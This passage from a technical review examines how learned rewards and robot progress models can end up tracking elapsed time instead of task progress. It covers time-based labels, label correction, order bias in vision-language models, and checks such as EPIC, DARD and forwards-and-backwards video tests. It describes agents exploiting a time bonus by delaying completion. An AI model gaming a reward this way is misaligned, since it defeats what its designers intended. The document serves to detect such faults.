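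For tasks that end on success, engineers could test whether the reward encourages delay by retraining with two different time limits. Without discounting, the plate-loading robot with its bonus of $0.01t$ does best by finishing at step 200 when that is the limit. If the limit were 400, finishing at step 400 would earn 898, so a well-trained agent would wait twice as long. If the reward did not favor waiting, the agent would have no reason to finish later under the longer limit. The test would not distinguish a bonus that rises with time from a constant positive reward, since both encourage delay.

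## Elapsed time as the training label in robot progress models

In the cases so far, elapsed time got into the learned reward by accident. In robotics, engineers often put it there on purpose. A progress model needs a target for every frame of its training videos, and having people judge how complete the task looks in each frame is slow and expensive. The usual substitute is normalised time. Frame $t$ of a successful demonstration with $T$ frames gets the label

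$$g_t = t/T,$$

so the labels rise in a straight line from about 0 to 1. A program can compute them from the length of the video alone. The only human judgement involved is that the demonstration succeeded.

In their survey of progress models, Zhang and colleagues call temporal order in successful demonstrations the most common source of fully automatic labels. Researchers were still using it in late 2026. *Progress Predicts Policy* (2026) uses normalised time minus 1 as its training label, so labels run from −1 at the start to 0 at the end. Nie and colleagues' method deals specifically with setbacks, but it still uses time labels for successful runs that go normally, and it leaves out frames recorded after completion.

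### What the label assumes

Normalised time equals progress only if the robot works at a constant pace and never undoes its own progress. A robot that does everything at half speed gets the same labels, because dividing by $T$ cancels the difference, but uneven speed causes errors. Suppose two operators steer the plate-loading robot by remote control, and each places a plate every 100 frames. The first finishes all four plates in 400 frames, so the moment when the second plate goes in is labelled 0.5. The other operator stops for 200 frames after the second plate and finishes in 600. The same scene is then labelled 0.33 when the pause begins and 0.67 when it ends, although nothing in the picture has changed. The pause also shifts labels far from it, so the moment when the first plate goes in is labelled 0.25 in the first video and 0.17 in the second.

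Some models use the time remaining instead. RynnValue, described in a survey by Liang and colleagues, estimates the seconds to completion. A pause would affect only the labels before it ends, but the labels would now depend on overall speed, since a robot at half speed has twice as many seconds left at every stage.

Training on many demonstrations can average out some of these errors. If a model sees one image at a time and training minimises the squared error, its best output for a scene is the average label for that scene, so one operator's pause matters little among hundreds of videos. Errors that most videos share remain. If flattening a shirt takes 70% of the time in nearly every demonstration, the model learns to rate a flat, unfolded shirt as 70% finished. Zhao and colleagues add that a model may fit differences between labels using incidental details such as texture or the speed of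 movement. A model that receives the whole video so far can predict the label even more easily by estimating how long the video has been running.

### Why the label can't tell a useful action from a slip

Some robot policies train on advantage labels, which mark the recorded actions that improved the situation most. One way to estimate an action's advantage is to measure the change in progress over the next $H$ frames. With normalised time, this is

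$$g_{t+H} - g_t = \frac{t+H}{T} - \frac{t}{T} = \frac{H}{T}.$$

As with the step counter, every frame gets the same value. In a 1,000-frame episode with $H = 50$, that value is 0.05, even for frames where the robot drops a plate.

The change varies between episodes only with their length, so it is 0.10 throughout a 500-frame episode. If engineers marked the 20% of frames with the largest change as good, they would select every frame of the shortest episodes, including any slips. This might favour efficient operators, but it could not identify the useful actions within a demonstration.

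UR-VC (Unsupervised Robotic Value Correction), which Zhao and colleagues introduced in July 2026, tries to repair the labels before any model trains on them, using the times at which similar scenes occur in other episodes. The correction for one frame has four steps:

1. SigLIP-2, a pretrained image network, converts every frame into a list of numbers. Frames with similar content get similar lists.
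2. From each of the other episodes, the algorithm takes the frames whose time labels are within 0.3 of the label it is correcting.
3. It keeps only the most similar of these frames from each episode, and discards that one too if its similarity is below 0.90 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.
4. The average time label of the remaining matches becomes the corrected label. If there are no matches, the original label stays.

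Suppose a grasp slips and smooth cloth wrinkles again. The frame just before the slip has a normalised-time label of 0.58, and the labels of matching scenes in other episodes also average 0.58. The frame just after the slip has a label of 0.60, but matching scenes in three other episodes have labels of 0.42, 0.45 and 0.48. The corrected label is their average, 0.45, so estimated progress falls by 0.13 while normalised time rises by 0.02.

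Zhao and colleagues allow only one match per episode because of how they model the errors. They treat each time label as the true progress plus a timing error specific to the episode. Neighbouring frames in one episode share nearly the same error, so averaging them would not reduce it. Errors from separate episodes tend to cancel, but only if some are positive and others negative. If flattening takes most of the time in every episode, the corrected labels contain the same distortion as the originals.

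### Whether a correlation of 0.98 is good news

Zhao and colleagues found that in their 150 garment-folding episodes, 98% of frames had a match of at least 0.90 in another episode, and 69.9% had one of at least 0.955. With about 10,000 episodes, these shares rose to 99.9% and 90.4%. The corrected labels also became smoother with more episodes.

After the correction, 13.4% of frames had a clearly negative advantage, while the corrected labels had a correlation of 0.98 with normalised time. "Clearly negative" means a fall of more than 0.02 over 5% of the episode, during which normalised time rises by 0.05.

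The corrected labels still follow time almost perfectly (0.98). This could mean that the demonstrations were mostly steady and the correction kept their overall order, or that the method left in much of the influence of time it was meant to remove. The 0.3 limit on each correction forces part of this agreement, so the 0.98 is weaker evidence for either interpretation.

A rough calculation shows how strong this effect is. Suppose the algorithm ignored the pictures and gave each frame the average label of 20 frames picked at random from those with labels within 0.3 of its own. If the original labels run evenly from 0 to 1, the new labels would still have a correlation of about 0.98 with normalised time. About 12% of frames would show a fall of more than 0.02, close to the 13.4% that Zhao and colleagues found. With 100 frames instead of 20, the correlation would be 0.99, and fewer than 1% of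 frames would show such a fall.

UR-VC's matches are not random. In the examples Zhao and colleagues show, the matching frames have the garment at the same stage of folding even when its colour differs. Neighbouring frames probably share many of their matches, which would reduce the noise. But they do not report how many matches a typical frame has, or what random matches would give. So neither the 0.98 nor the 13.4% shows that the falls are real setbacks. A comparison with human judgements of the same moments would be better evidence.

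The limit also prevents UR-VC from fully correcting the worst setbacks. If a nearly folded garment at 0.8 slides off the table and has to start again from a heap, the best matches are near 0, far outside the permitted range. The corrected label can't go below 0.5, and if no frame within the range looks similar enough, the label stays at 0.8.

### The test on a real robot

Zhao and colleagues trained two policies on the same 5,700 folding demonstrations and 1,795 recovery demonstrations, in which the cloth passes through messy states. One policy had no advantage labels. For the other, they added the words "advantage: positive" to the robot's instruction on the 20% of frames with the highest corrected advantage, and they gave the robot the same words during the test. Each policy folded six garments five times on each of six table surfaces.

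| Table surface | Successes without advantage labels (of 30) | Successes with UR-VC labels (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Bare table | 27 | 29 |
| Beige cloth | 21 | 22 |
| Blue-grey cloth | 15 | 13 |
| Light-yellow cloth | 19 | 27 |
| Light-grey cloth | 23 | 24 |
| Khaki cloth | 26 | 27 |
| Total (of 180) | 131 (72.8%) | 142 (78.9%) |

Eight of the 11 extra successes come from the light-yellow cloth. Even if all 180 trials were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the improvement would run from about −3 to +15 percentage points, so chance could explain the result. The true uncertainty is larger, because the trials reused the same garments and Zhao and colleagues trained only one policy of each kind. They reasonably describe the result as a positive trend.

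The experiment also lacks a policy trained with advantage labels from uncorrected time. It only compares training with advantage labels to training without them, so even a large improvement would not show that the correction caused it.

### Rising values from models without time labels

The same pattern appears in models that nobody trained to predict $t/T$. Vision-language models take images and text as input and answer in text. In *Vision Language Models Are In-Context Value Learners*, Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2025) asked such models to estimate what percentage of a robot's task was complete in each frame of a video. When the frames were in chronological order, the estimates rose steadily, often in a nearly straight line, whether the robot was succeeding or failing. The models also often ignored the task description.

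Ma and colleagues hypothesize, but did not test, that the cause is the models' training on captions and questions about ordered video, which may have made chronological order a cue in itself. The answer format may also contribute, because the model writes its percentages one after another, with the earlier ones in its context. Ma and colleagues count this as an advantage, since a model that has already written 50% for one frame is unlikely to write it again for another. When the frames are in order, the same tendency would push each number above the last.

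Generative Value Learning (GVL) shuffles a video's frames before a model estimates the percentage of the task completed in each one. The first frame stays at the front, labeled 0% complete. Without it, the direction of time could be ambiguous, because a video of a door opening looks like a reversed video of it closing. The model is told that the other frames are in random order and asked to describe each one before giving its percentage. A program then puts the answers back in chronological order. If the model simply wrote rising numbers, the reordered values would be unrelated to the true order.

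Without shuffling, the scores for successful and failed videos had largely the same distribution, so they could not separate the two. Shuffling made the distributions distinct. Ma and colleagues tested this on six simulated tasks for two-armed robots, with 1,000 episodes per task and a success rate of about half. They classified a video as a success if its Value-Order Correlation (VOC), the rank correlation between the model's values and the frames' chronological order, was high enough. This was right for 71% of videos, compared with 62% when they asked the model directly whether the robot had succeeded. With one example video in the prompt, the VOC method's accuracy rose to 75%.

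The benefit varied with the data. On videos from RT-1, a collection of demonstrations by people steering robots, the average VOC was 0.74. On 250 harder two-armed tasks, the median was 0.12, rising to 0.37 with one example from the same task. The correct percentages in these examples come from normalised time, so GVL does use time labels when it includes examples. Low scores are hard to interpret. RoboNet, another robot dataset, averaged −0.85 with Gemini 1.5 Pro but 0.24 with GPT-4o. Ma and colleagues link a cluster of scores at −1 to refusals and badly formatted answers, so a very low average may result more from the model's failed replies than from the videos.

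Ma and colleagues also used the values to weight training data for a real robot on seven tasks, with ten trials each. With the weighting, the robot did better on four tasks, equally well on one and worse on two. Those two tasks had the lowest VOCs, 0.09 and 0.19, and they blame a camera view that did not show progress clearly.

### What shuffling throws away

The order of frames can help show how far a task has progressed. If a robot has to press a button three times, the scene after the first press may look the same as the scene after the third, and only the earlier frames show how many presses have happened. Shuffling the frames keeps all three presses but removes their order. Ma and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with wiping and stirring. GVL also needs the complete video, so a robot that used it while working would have to query the model again at every step.

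Ziakas and Russo (2025), in *Test-Time Adaptation for Generalizable Task Progress Estimation*, object that shuffling discards temporal order. Their model keeps the frames in order and is trained on normalised time from 2,986 demonstrations. Part of the network keeps updating its parameters as it processes a new video, which gives it a memory of earlier frames. On familiar tasks, the model's VOC was 0.78, against 0.27 for GVL without examples. On nine sets of videos with new tasks, settings or robots, it scored between 0.49 and 0.82, while GVL scored between 0.16 and 0.37. A version that received only the last eight frames and reset its memory each time scored 0.20 on familiar tasks.

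Ziakas and Russo conclude that preserving order is important, and their objection to shuffling is sound for tasks such as the three button presses. But their experiment is weak evidence that their own model measures progress better, because all the test videos were expert demonstrations, on which a step counter would have a perfect VOC of 1. A network with a running memory could do well by tracking either what the robot had done or how long the video had been running. Ziakas and Russo tried to discourage reliance on elapsed time by training on short, varied stretches of video, but without failed or interrupted videos in the test, the scores can't show whether this worked.

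### Newer models

Ma and colleagues ran their main experiments on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is several generations old as of late 2026. *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 35 robot tasks. One test plays a successful video forwards and then backwards as a single sequence, so elapsed time keeps rising while progress falls in the second half. A model that tracked only elapsed time would score 0, and a perfect progress model would score 1. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.96, Gemini 4 Argon 0.89, Claude Opus 5.5 0.81 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 0.76. These models clearly do more than count frames, at least in this setting. But the prompt for GPT-6.1 Sol included an instruction to remove credit for undone work, so its score doesn't show how it would respond to a plain request for percentages.

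Another method from the same year, *TOPReward* (2026), still tracks elapsed time much more closely. It shows an unmodified vision-language model longer and longer opening stretches of a video and uses the model's probability that the task is complete as the measure of progress. With a 32-billion-parameter model, it scored 0.94 when Liu and colleagues played the videos forwards only, but 0.25 on the forwards-and-backwards test. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 0.82 and 0.39 on the same tests, so a larger model did not solve the problem. Liu and colleagues had removed written timestamps from the input, but each stretch is still longer than the one before, which may be enough to indicate elapsed time.

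The general-purpose models did worse on real failures than on reversed video. When a robot made a mistake, the four models' values fell in only 47% to 66% of cases, depending on the model and the set of videos. GPT-6.1 Sol's values also rose in 55% of cases where the robot carried on without correcting its mistake. Liu and colleagues count any such rise as an error, but some rises may be reasonable, because a robot that has dropped one plate can still load the next.

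Order can also mislead a model when it sees only two images. In *EgoTSR++*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed models two frames from a robot video and asked which was closer to completion. Qwen3.5 was right 91.8% of the time when the later frame came second and 15.8% of the time when it came first. A model that always chose the second image would score 100% and 0%. Qwen3.5's bias is towards position in the prompt, since two still images contain no running time. The older GPT-o3 did not show this bias and was right about 65% to 73% of the time in both orders, on pairs of frames that were further apart. Whether a model confuses order with progress therefore depends on the model and on how the question is put, and models released in 2026 can still do it.

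### The case for time labels

The strongest argument for normalised time is that its errors are often small. If a robot works steadily except for one pause that takes up a tenth of the video, no label is wrong by more than 0.1. Human ratings of progress are subjective and may well vary by that much. The labels also cost nothing, so engineers can use thousands of demonstrations. A model that judges single images will then average out many of the timing errors that differ between demonstrations.

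The argument depends on clean demonstrations, but these can also teach a model to use elapsed time as a shortcut. *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?* also tested a robot policy after an interval in which nothing happened, and the policy overestimated how far it had got. The demonstrations contained so few idle stretches that nothing in training had penalised it for relying on time. This was a policy with memory rather than a progress model, but a progress model that receives a whole video could learn the same shortcut from the same kind of data.

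Time labels are therefore safer when engineers use them only on recordings that suit them. Nie and colleagues do this in part. To teach their model about stalls and setbacks, they use frames with no time labels, only comparisons with other frames. Before training, engineers could also match similar scenes across episodes, as UR-VC does but without its 0.3 limit, and measure how much their time labels differ. Large differences would suggest uneven or interrupted demonstrations. Small differences would justify slightly more trust in the labels, though this check could not detect a distortion that all the demonstrations share.

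## Checks on existing comparisons and on the reward's outputs

Before collecting new episodes, engineers can check whether the learned reward depends on elapsed time. The easiest checks use the labelled comparisons they already have. Others use the learned reward's output on stored frames, and the most demanding require a known reward to compare it with.

### An elapsed-time baseline

The first check is to score a step counter on the same test pairs as the model, with the same rule for ties. This takes only the start step and length of each segment. If the counter gets 80% of the pairs right, a model that gets 88% is only 8 points better than the counter, though it is 38 points better than chance. If the counter gets 99%, as it would on pairs drawn with T-REX's start-time rule, the test can't show whether a model relies on time.

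A counter that gets 20% of the comparisons right is as much of a warning as one that gets 80%, because a network can learn to prefer earlier moments as easily as later ones. When the segments differ in length, the score also depends on the level $\beta$, so fitting both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to the training pairs gives a fairer baseline.

The repetition predictor in *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?* is a baseline of this kind for robot policies. It predicts the most common count at the same timestep in other demonstrations. On demonstrations with three repetitions, it was as accurate on two real-robot datasets as on the easier of the two main tasks. It was less accurate on broader real data, where the pace was less regular, so one can't assume that a baseline's accuracy on one dataset will hold on another.

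A reward model can be as accurate as a counter of elapsed time without relying on elapsed time itself. If each gets 80% of the pairs right, they could still disagree on up to 40% of them. Counting how often both rank the same segment higher measures their agreement directly and doesn't require labels.

A reward model can beat the step counter and still be flawed. In the experiments by Tien and colleagues, a step counter would tie on every test pair and score 50%, far below the learned rewards, yet the agents trained on those rewards still did badly. The baseline only tests for reliance on elapsed time, and those rewards had other faults.

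### Accuracy where time gives the wrong answer

The next check splits the test pairs by whether the counter's prediction matches the label. Suppose the two match on 800 of 1,000 pairs. A model that gets 96% of those and 56% of the other 200 right has 768 + 112 = 880 correct answers, so its reported accuracy is 88%. That overall figure doesn't show that the model does little better than guessing when the earlier segment is better. A model that used only elapsed time would score 100% on the first group and 0% on the second.

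The second group is usually small. With 200 independent pairs, a score of 56% has a 95% confidence interval of about 49% to 63%, which is consistent with guessing. The real uncertainty is often larger because many pairs share episodes. For example, the 1,770 test pairs of Tien and colleagues came from only 60 episodes. Computing the interval by resampling whole episodes instead of pairs accounts for this overlap.

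A low score in the second group can also come from bad labels. Suppose the later segment is better in 950 of 1,000 pairs, and the rater mislabels one pair in ten at random. The counter then disagrees with 140 labels, 95 of which are wrong, so the second group contains most of the rater's errors. Even the true reward would match only 45 of those 140 labels, or 32%, compared with 99% of the labels on the remaining pairs.

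Engineers should therefore have that group labelled again before drawing conclusions, which takes little work because the group is small and the clips already exist. If the model still does badly, they can sort its errors by the gap between the segments' start times. A rising time bonus favours the later segment more strongly as the gap widens, so errors concentrated at wide gaps suggest that time is the cause.

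Pairs drawn with the start-time rule leave the second group empty. Engineers can fill it by cutting new segments from the same episodes and choosing each segment's start time independently. No new labeling is needed if the labels come from the ranking of the episodes, but they will include the kind of error that the rule prevents.

### Time-matched pairs

A reward model that depends only on elapsed time gives both sides of a time-matched pair the same reward, so its accuracy on these pairs is 50%. A model with accuracy well above 50% has learned something besides the exact timestep. But a time term added to the reward cancels in these pairs, so a model that outputs the true reward plus a bonus that rises steeply with time still has 100% accuracy.

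The two tests are more informative together. High accuracy on time-matched pairs and low accuracy on pairs that elapsed time would rank incorrectly suggest that the model has learned the task but also rewards elapsed time. If both accuracies are low, the model may be tracking little besides elapsed time, or it may just be a poor model.

Exact matches are rare in a random test set. If segment starts are drawn independently from 1,000 possible steps, only one pair in 1,000 has identical starts, while about 2% start within 10 steps of each other. These near matches are a reasonable substitute for exact matches, but not when pairs are drawn with the start-time rule. Under that rule, the better segment is never the earlier one, even in near matches, and elapsed time alone would rank about 94% of them correctly. Engineers would therefore have to cut new, exactly matched segments from the stored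 episodes.

A network that estimates elapsed time from the image, such as from the missing bricks in Breakout, can also pass a check that uses time-matched pairs, because those pairs don't separate the visual cue from the achievement.

### The reward's output against the timestep

Engineers can also run the learned reward on every stored frame and plot the output against the timestep. A straight line fitted to the points shows how much the reward rises per step and the share of its variation that time explains. If the points stay close to the same line in failed episodes, the reward probably isn't responding to what happened in them.

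In successful episodes, a high correlation between reward and elapsed time doesn't by itself show which one the model has learned to track, progress or time, because real progress also rises over time. A smooth reward curve doesn't rule out the shortcut either. *RynnValue* (2026), which introduces the time-to-completion model, describes how a network shown several frames can learn a typical value curve from their positions in the sequence, producing smooth curves that don't respond to setbacks or failures.

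An episode that goes wrong can be more informative than hundreds that go well. Bewley and colleagues plotted a learned reward over a 20-step episode in which one simulated aircraft had to follow another. The reward rose for the first 16 steps as the follower closed in, then dropped sharply when the follower flew below the minimum altitude, whereas a reward based on elapsed time would have kept rising.

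One can separate time from quality more systematically by holding each constant in turn. This requires a measure of each frame's true quality, such as the number of plates in the rack. Suppose the learned reward is 0.5 per plate plus 0.001 per timestep, and the recordings include a fast robot and a slow one.

| Frame | Plates in rack | Timestep | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast robot | 2 | 250 | 1.25 |
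| Fast robot | 3 | 300 | 1.80 |
| Slow robot | 1 | 300 | 0.80 |
| Slow robot | 2 | 450 | 1.45 |

At step 300, the reward ranks the robots correctly. Engineers could repeat this comparison across many episodes by measuring the rank correlation between reward and plates in narrow bands of time, such as steps 295 to 305. A reward that tracks only elapsed time is almost constant within a band, so its correlation should be near zero unless later frames in the band tend to be better. But the example reward passes this check, because its time term barely changes within a band, just as it cancels in time-matched pairs.

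Comparing frames with the same number of plates in the rack isolates the effect of time on the reward. With two plates in the rack, the reward rises by 0.20 between step 250 and step 450, or 0.001 per step. A regression of the reward on both plates and timestep would recover the same slope using all the frames. The estimate is imprecise when plates and time rise together in nearly every episode, so slow robots and interrupted runs are useful.

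Knox and colleagues used a similar control to study people's choices between clips. Among pairs whose summed rewards differed by the same amount, choices still correlated with how much each clip improved the van's position (a rank correlation of at least 0.3), so summed reward did not fully explain the choices.

The method's weak point is its measure of quality. A robot carrying its third plate is further along than one idling with two plates in the rack, but both have the same plate count. If robots tend to be carrying something in the later frames, that unmeasured progress will appear in the regression as an effect of time.

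When the inputs are named quantities instead of pixels, engineers can also compute how much the reward would change if one input rose slightly. Tien and colleagues did this at every timestep for the reaching arm and traced its spinning to a small reward for joint speed. A reward that rises only slightly with a time cue can matter just as much if the agent can increase the cue far enough.

### Distances from a known reward

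In a simulated benchmark, engineers usually know the true reward and can measure how far the learned one is from it. Comparing the outputs directly would be too strict, because potential-based shaping and multiplication by a positive number leave the best policies unchanged. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance that ignores both, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It first converts each reward $R$ to a standardised form:

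$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

Here, action $a$ takes the agent from state $s$ to state $s'$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn independently at random, usually from recorded data, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over those draws. Any shaping cancels in this form. EPIC then finds the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised rewards over a sample of transitions and converts it to a distance:

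$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

Perfectly correlated rewards have a distance of 0, uncorrelated ones 0.71 and exact opposites 1.

Now let the reward be $f(t)$, where $t$ is the timestep of $s$ and $t'$ that of $s'$. With $\bar f$ for the mean of $f$ over the sampled states, the standardised form is

$$f(t) + \gamma f(t') - f(t) - \gamma \bar f = \gamma\big(f(t') - \bar f\big).$$

This is not zero, although a time bonus in a fixed-length episode is a form of shaping. The bonus is equivalent to shaping only when time advances one step at a time. Potentials that reproduce the bonus for moving from step 100 to step 101 don't reproduce it for a jump from step 100 to step 700, and EPIC's independent draws include such jumps. Gleave and colleagues allow impossible transitions on purpose, since a change in the environment might make them possible.

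The same algebra applies to any network that scores only the current observation. Its standardised reward is its score for the next observation, shifted and multiplied by a constant. The EPIC distance between such a network and a step counter therefore contains the same information as the correlation in the plot against time. A correlation of 0.98 becomes a distance of 0.10, and the distance is as ambiguous as the correlation when real progress also rises over time.

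Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, object to the impossible transitions. A learned reward can give arbitrary outputs for transitions unlike its training data, such as a home robot teleporting across a room. They propose DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), which uses a model of the environment to sample states the agent could actually reach:

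$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big].$$

$S'$ is now a state reachable from $s$ in one step, and $S''$ one reachable from $s'$. The distance formula is unchanged.

DARD predicted the results of training better than EPIC did on a simulated reaching task. A reward learned from preferences produced a policy with a return of 32.8, while one fitted directly to reward values produced a policy with a return of 82.3. EPIC put the preference-learned reward slightly closer to the true reward (a distance of 0.165, against 0.182 for the fitted one), but DARD correctly put the fitted reward closer (0.050 against 0.064). The objection about impossible transitions is weaker for networks that score a single observation, because their input never includes an impossible next state.

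For a time bonus, every reachable next state has the timestep $t+1$, so DARD's transformed reward is

$$f(t) + \gamma f(t+1) - f(t) - \gamma f(t+1) = 0.$$

The DARD distance between the true reward and the true reward plus $f(t)$ is therefore exactly 0. If the learned reward depends only on elapsed time, the transformed values are all 0 and the correlation is undefined. In practice, a network would only approximate a function of time, and DARD would measure the correlation between its leftover errors and the true reward.

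DARD can still detect a time cue that the agent controls, if the model of the environment includes the action that produces the cue. For a reward $g(s)$ that depends only on the state, the transformed value is $\gamma$ times the difference between $g(s')$ and the average of $g$ over the reachable next states. If the cooking robot can open a packet or leave it closed, opening it has an above-average value, and the distance from the true reward grows.

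DARD compares neighbouring states, which also makes it sensitive to noise when rewards change slowly. In a maze task with very short timesteps, the DARD distance between a learned reward and the true one was 0.195, while the EPIC distance was 0.015. When Wulfe and colleagues made the timesteps five times longer, the DARD distance fell to 0.016. This limitation matters for time cues because many of them change slowly.

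### How the length of episodes affects these distances

In fixed-length episodes, an exact time bonus doesn't change the best policy if the state includes the timestep. DARD's distance of 0 is then correct, and EPIC's positive distance is a false alarm.

The same bonus can make an agent delay when episodes end on success, but the DARD calculation above assumes that the episode always continues. Even if an extra state with zero rewards represents the end of an episode, DARD compares states only one or two steps ahead. With a bonus of $0.01t$, the plate-loading robot misses bonuses totaling 197.1 by step 200 if it finishes after 20 steps. Only the next of these, worth 0.2, would affect the transformed reward, and it would be small compared with the 100 for completing the task. The DARD distance could therefore be small even though the best policy has changed from finishing quickly to waiting.

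EPIC registers the bonus, but its formula for $f(t)$ is the same whether or not the bonus is harmful. Gleave and colleagues developed EPIC for tasks that never end. To meet its requirements, Wulfe and colleagues ran one of their tasks for a fixed 400 steps to approximate an endless one.

Adding a constant to the reward at every step also leaves both distances unchanged. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) describes such shifts as policy-preserving. That is true in endless tasks with discounting, but in a race, such a shift can make never finishing the best policy.

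Gleave and colleagues also tested a simpler measure that handles early endings better. It takes the correlation between the total rewards that two functions give to whole episodes and converts it to a distance with the same formula. Suppose the recordings contain a robot that finishes after 20 steps, one that finishes after 200 and one that idles for 200. Without discounting, their true returns are 100, 100 and 0, and their returns with the bonus are 101.9, 299 and 199. The correlation is about 0.01, for a distance of 0.70, so the measure detects the harmful bonus. If every episode had to last 200 steps, the bonus would do no harm. It would add 199 to all three returns, so the correlation would be 1 and the distance 0.

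Gleave and colleagues warn against relying on this measure alone, because shaping can distort it when episodes start in different states. In one task, it gave a distance of 0.56 between two rewards that lead to the same best policies. The measure also works only if episodes vary in length for reasons other than quality. A bonus for taking longer shows up if every fast robot succeeds and every slow one fails, but it may not if all successful robots take the same time.

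All these distances depend on the data used to compute them. Gleave and colleagues built a reward that matched the true one except near a false goal on the far side of a wall. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017 on data from random actions, which rarely reached the false goal, and 0.397 on a mixture of random and expert actions. Tien and colleagues found a similar gap with a learned reward. Its distance was 0.210 on the data used for reward learning and 0.707 on the states the trained agent visited, where it had essentially no correlation with the true reward. Computing the distance on stored comparisons alone would have given only the 0.210 figure.

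A known reward is rarely available outside benchmarks, but where one exists, EPIC is quick to compute. On a simple task, Gleave and colleagues made 25 comparisons in 17 seconds with a low-precision version, while training policies on the same rewards took over four hours.

In the table, "derived" means that a check comes from the calculations above, not from a published procedure. For the published distances, the results for time bonuses are also derived.

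| Check | Data needed | Fault it can catch | Fault it can miss | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step counter as baseline | Start steps and labels of test pairs | A test that a clock can pass | A time bonus in a model that beats the counter | Derived; published for robot policies |
| Accuracy split by whether time is right | The same, with reliable labels | A time bonus strong enough to reverse rankings | A bonus that changes no ranking in the test set | Derived |
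| Time-matched pairs | Labelled pairs with equal starts | A reward that is only a clock | An added time term | Derived |
| Reward plotted against timestep | Stored episodes, including failures | Output that rises regardless of events | A time term hidden by real progress | Published plots of learned rewards; use for time derived |
| Quality within time bands | Frames with a quality measure | A reward that is only a clock | An added time term | Derived |
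| Time at constant quality | The same, with varied pace | An added time term | A bonus in situations missing from the data | Derived; similar control published for human choices |
| EPIC | Transitions and a known reward | A time term, harmful or not | A constant bonus per step | Published by Gleave and colleagues |
| DARD | The same, plus a model of the environment | A time cue the agent can change | An exact time term, even one that rewards delay | Published by Wulfe and colleagues |
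| Correlation of episode returns | Whole episodes of varied length and a known reward | A time term that favours longer episodes | The same term if recorded lengths don't vary | Published by Gleave and colleagues as a baseline |

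## Checks that reverse, shuffle or freeze an episode

Engineers can also separate elapsed time from progress by editing a recording of a successful episode. Playing it backwards makes progress fall while playback time still rises, and holding one frame stops progress while time passes. These checks don't require a known reward, and most don't need human labels.

### Value-Order Correlation

The most common test of progress models, Value-Order Correlation (VOC), uses the recording unaltered. For $N$ frames without ties, this rank correlation between the model's values and the timesteps is

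$$\text{VOC} = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of frame $i$. If a model gives five successive frames the values 10, 20, 40, 30 and 50, two frames are each one rank out of place, so VOC is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

Ma and colleagues introduced VOC along with Generative Value Learning. VOC uses the timestamps that every video has instead of progress labels, which are rare. Liu and colleagues point out that comparing ranks also allows for an uneven pace and for models that use different scales.

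A model whose output always rises gets a perfect VOC of 1, because its values and the timesteps put the frames in the same order. The score is the same whether the output rises because the robot is loading plates or because the model is counting frames. Liu and colleagues scored a straight line that rises with playback time, and it got a VOC of 1. It also got full marks for stability, a measure that penalises values that fluctuate or stay flat during expert demonstrations.

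Liang and colleagues ran a similar control on their recordings of real robots. Elapsed time scored 1.000, while the best evaluator they tested, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 0.929. They used ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which also lowers a model's score if its values rise along a curve instead of a straight line. A low VOC on clean demonstrations therefore suggests a poor progress model, but a high VOC is equally consistent with a good model and with one that only tracks elapsed time.

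### Playing an episode forwards and then backwards

The forwards-and-backwards test by Liu and colleagues can distinguish these. Its score, Cycle-VOC, averages two correlations, one with rising progress in the forward half and one with falling progress in the backward half.

Suppose a video shows a rack holding 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 plates, then 3, 2, 1 and 0. A model that counts plates scores +1 in both halves, so its Cycle-VOC is 1. A model that counts frames outputs 0 to 8. It scores +1 in the forward half but −1 in the backward half, because its values keep rising as the plates leave the rack, so its Cycle-VOC is 0.

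A clock scores 0 on Cycle-VOC, but so does a constant output, and random outputs average about 0. The score for the backward half, which Liu and colleagues call VROC, is more useful because it is −1 for a clock and about 0 for a model that doesn't respond.

The table gives the scores of all 17 models that Liu and colleagues tested without examples of the task. The backward scores are calculated as twice Cycle-VOC minus VOC, because the forward half of each cycle is the ordinary video. Memory-VOC is VOC measured on long episodes in which similar scenes recur, such as repeated button presses.

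| Model | VOC | Cycle-VOC | Backward half (derived) | Memory-VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line over time | 1.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Robometer-4B | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| Flora | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| RynnValue-8B | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.93 | −0.25 |
| RynnValue-4B | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.90 | −0.24 |
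| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| ProcVLM-2B | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.81 |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.82 |
| TOPReward-8B | 0.82 | 0.39 | −0.04 | 0.39 |
| RoboFAC-7B | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.53 | −0.25 |
| VLAC-8B | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| TOPReward-32B | 0.94 | 0.25 | −0.43 | 0.91 |
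| VLAC-2B | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| LIV | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

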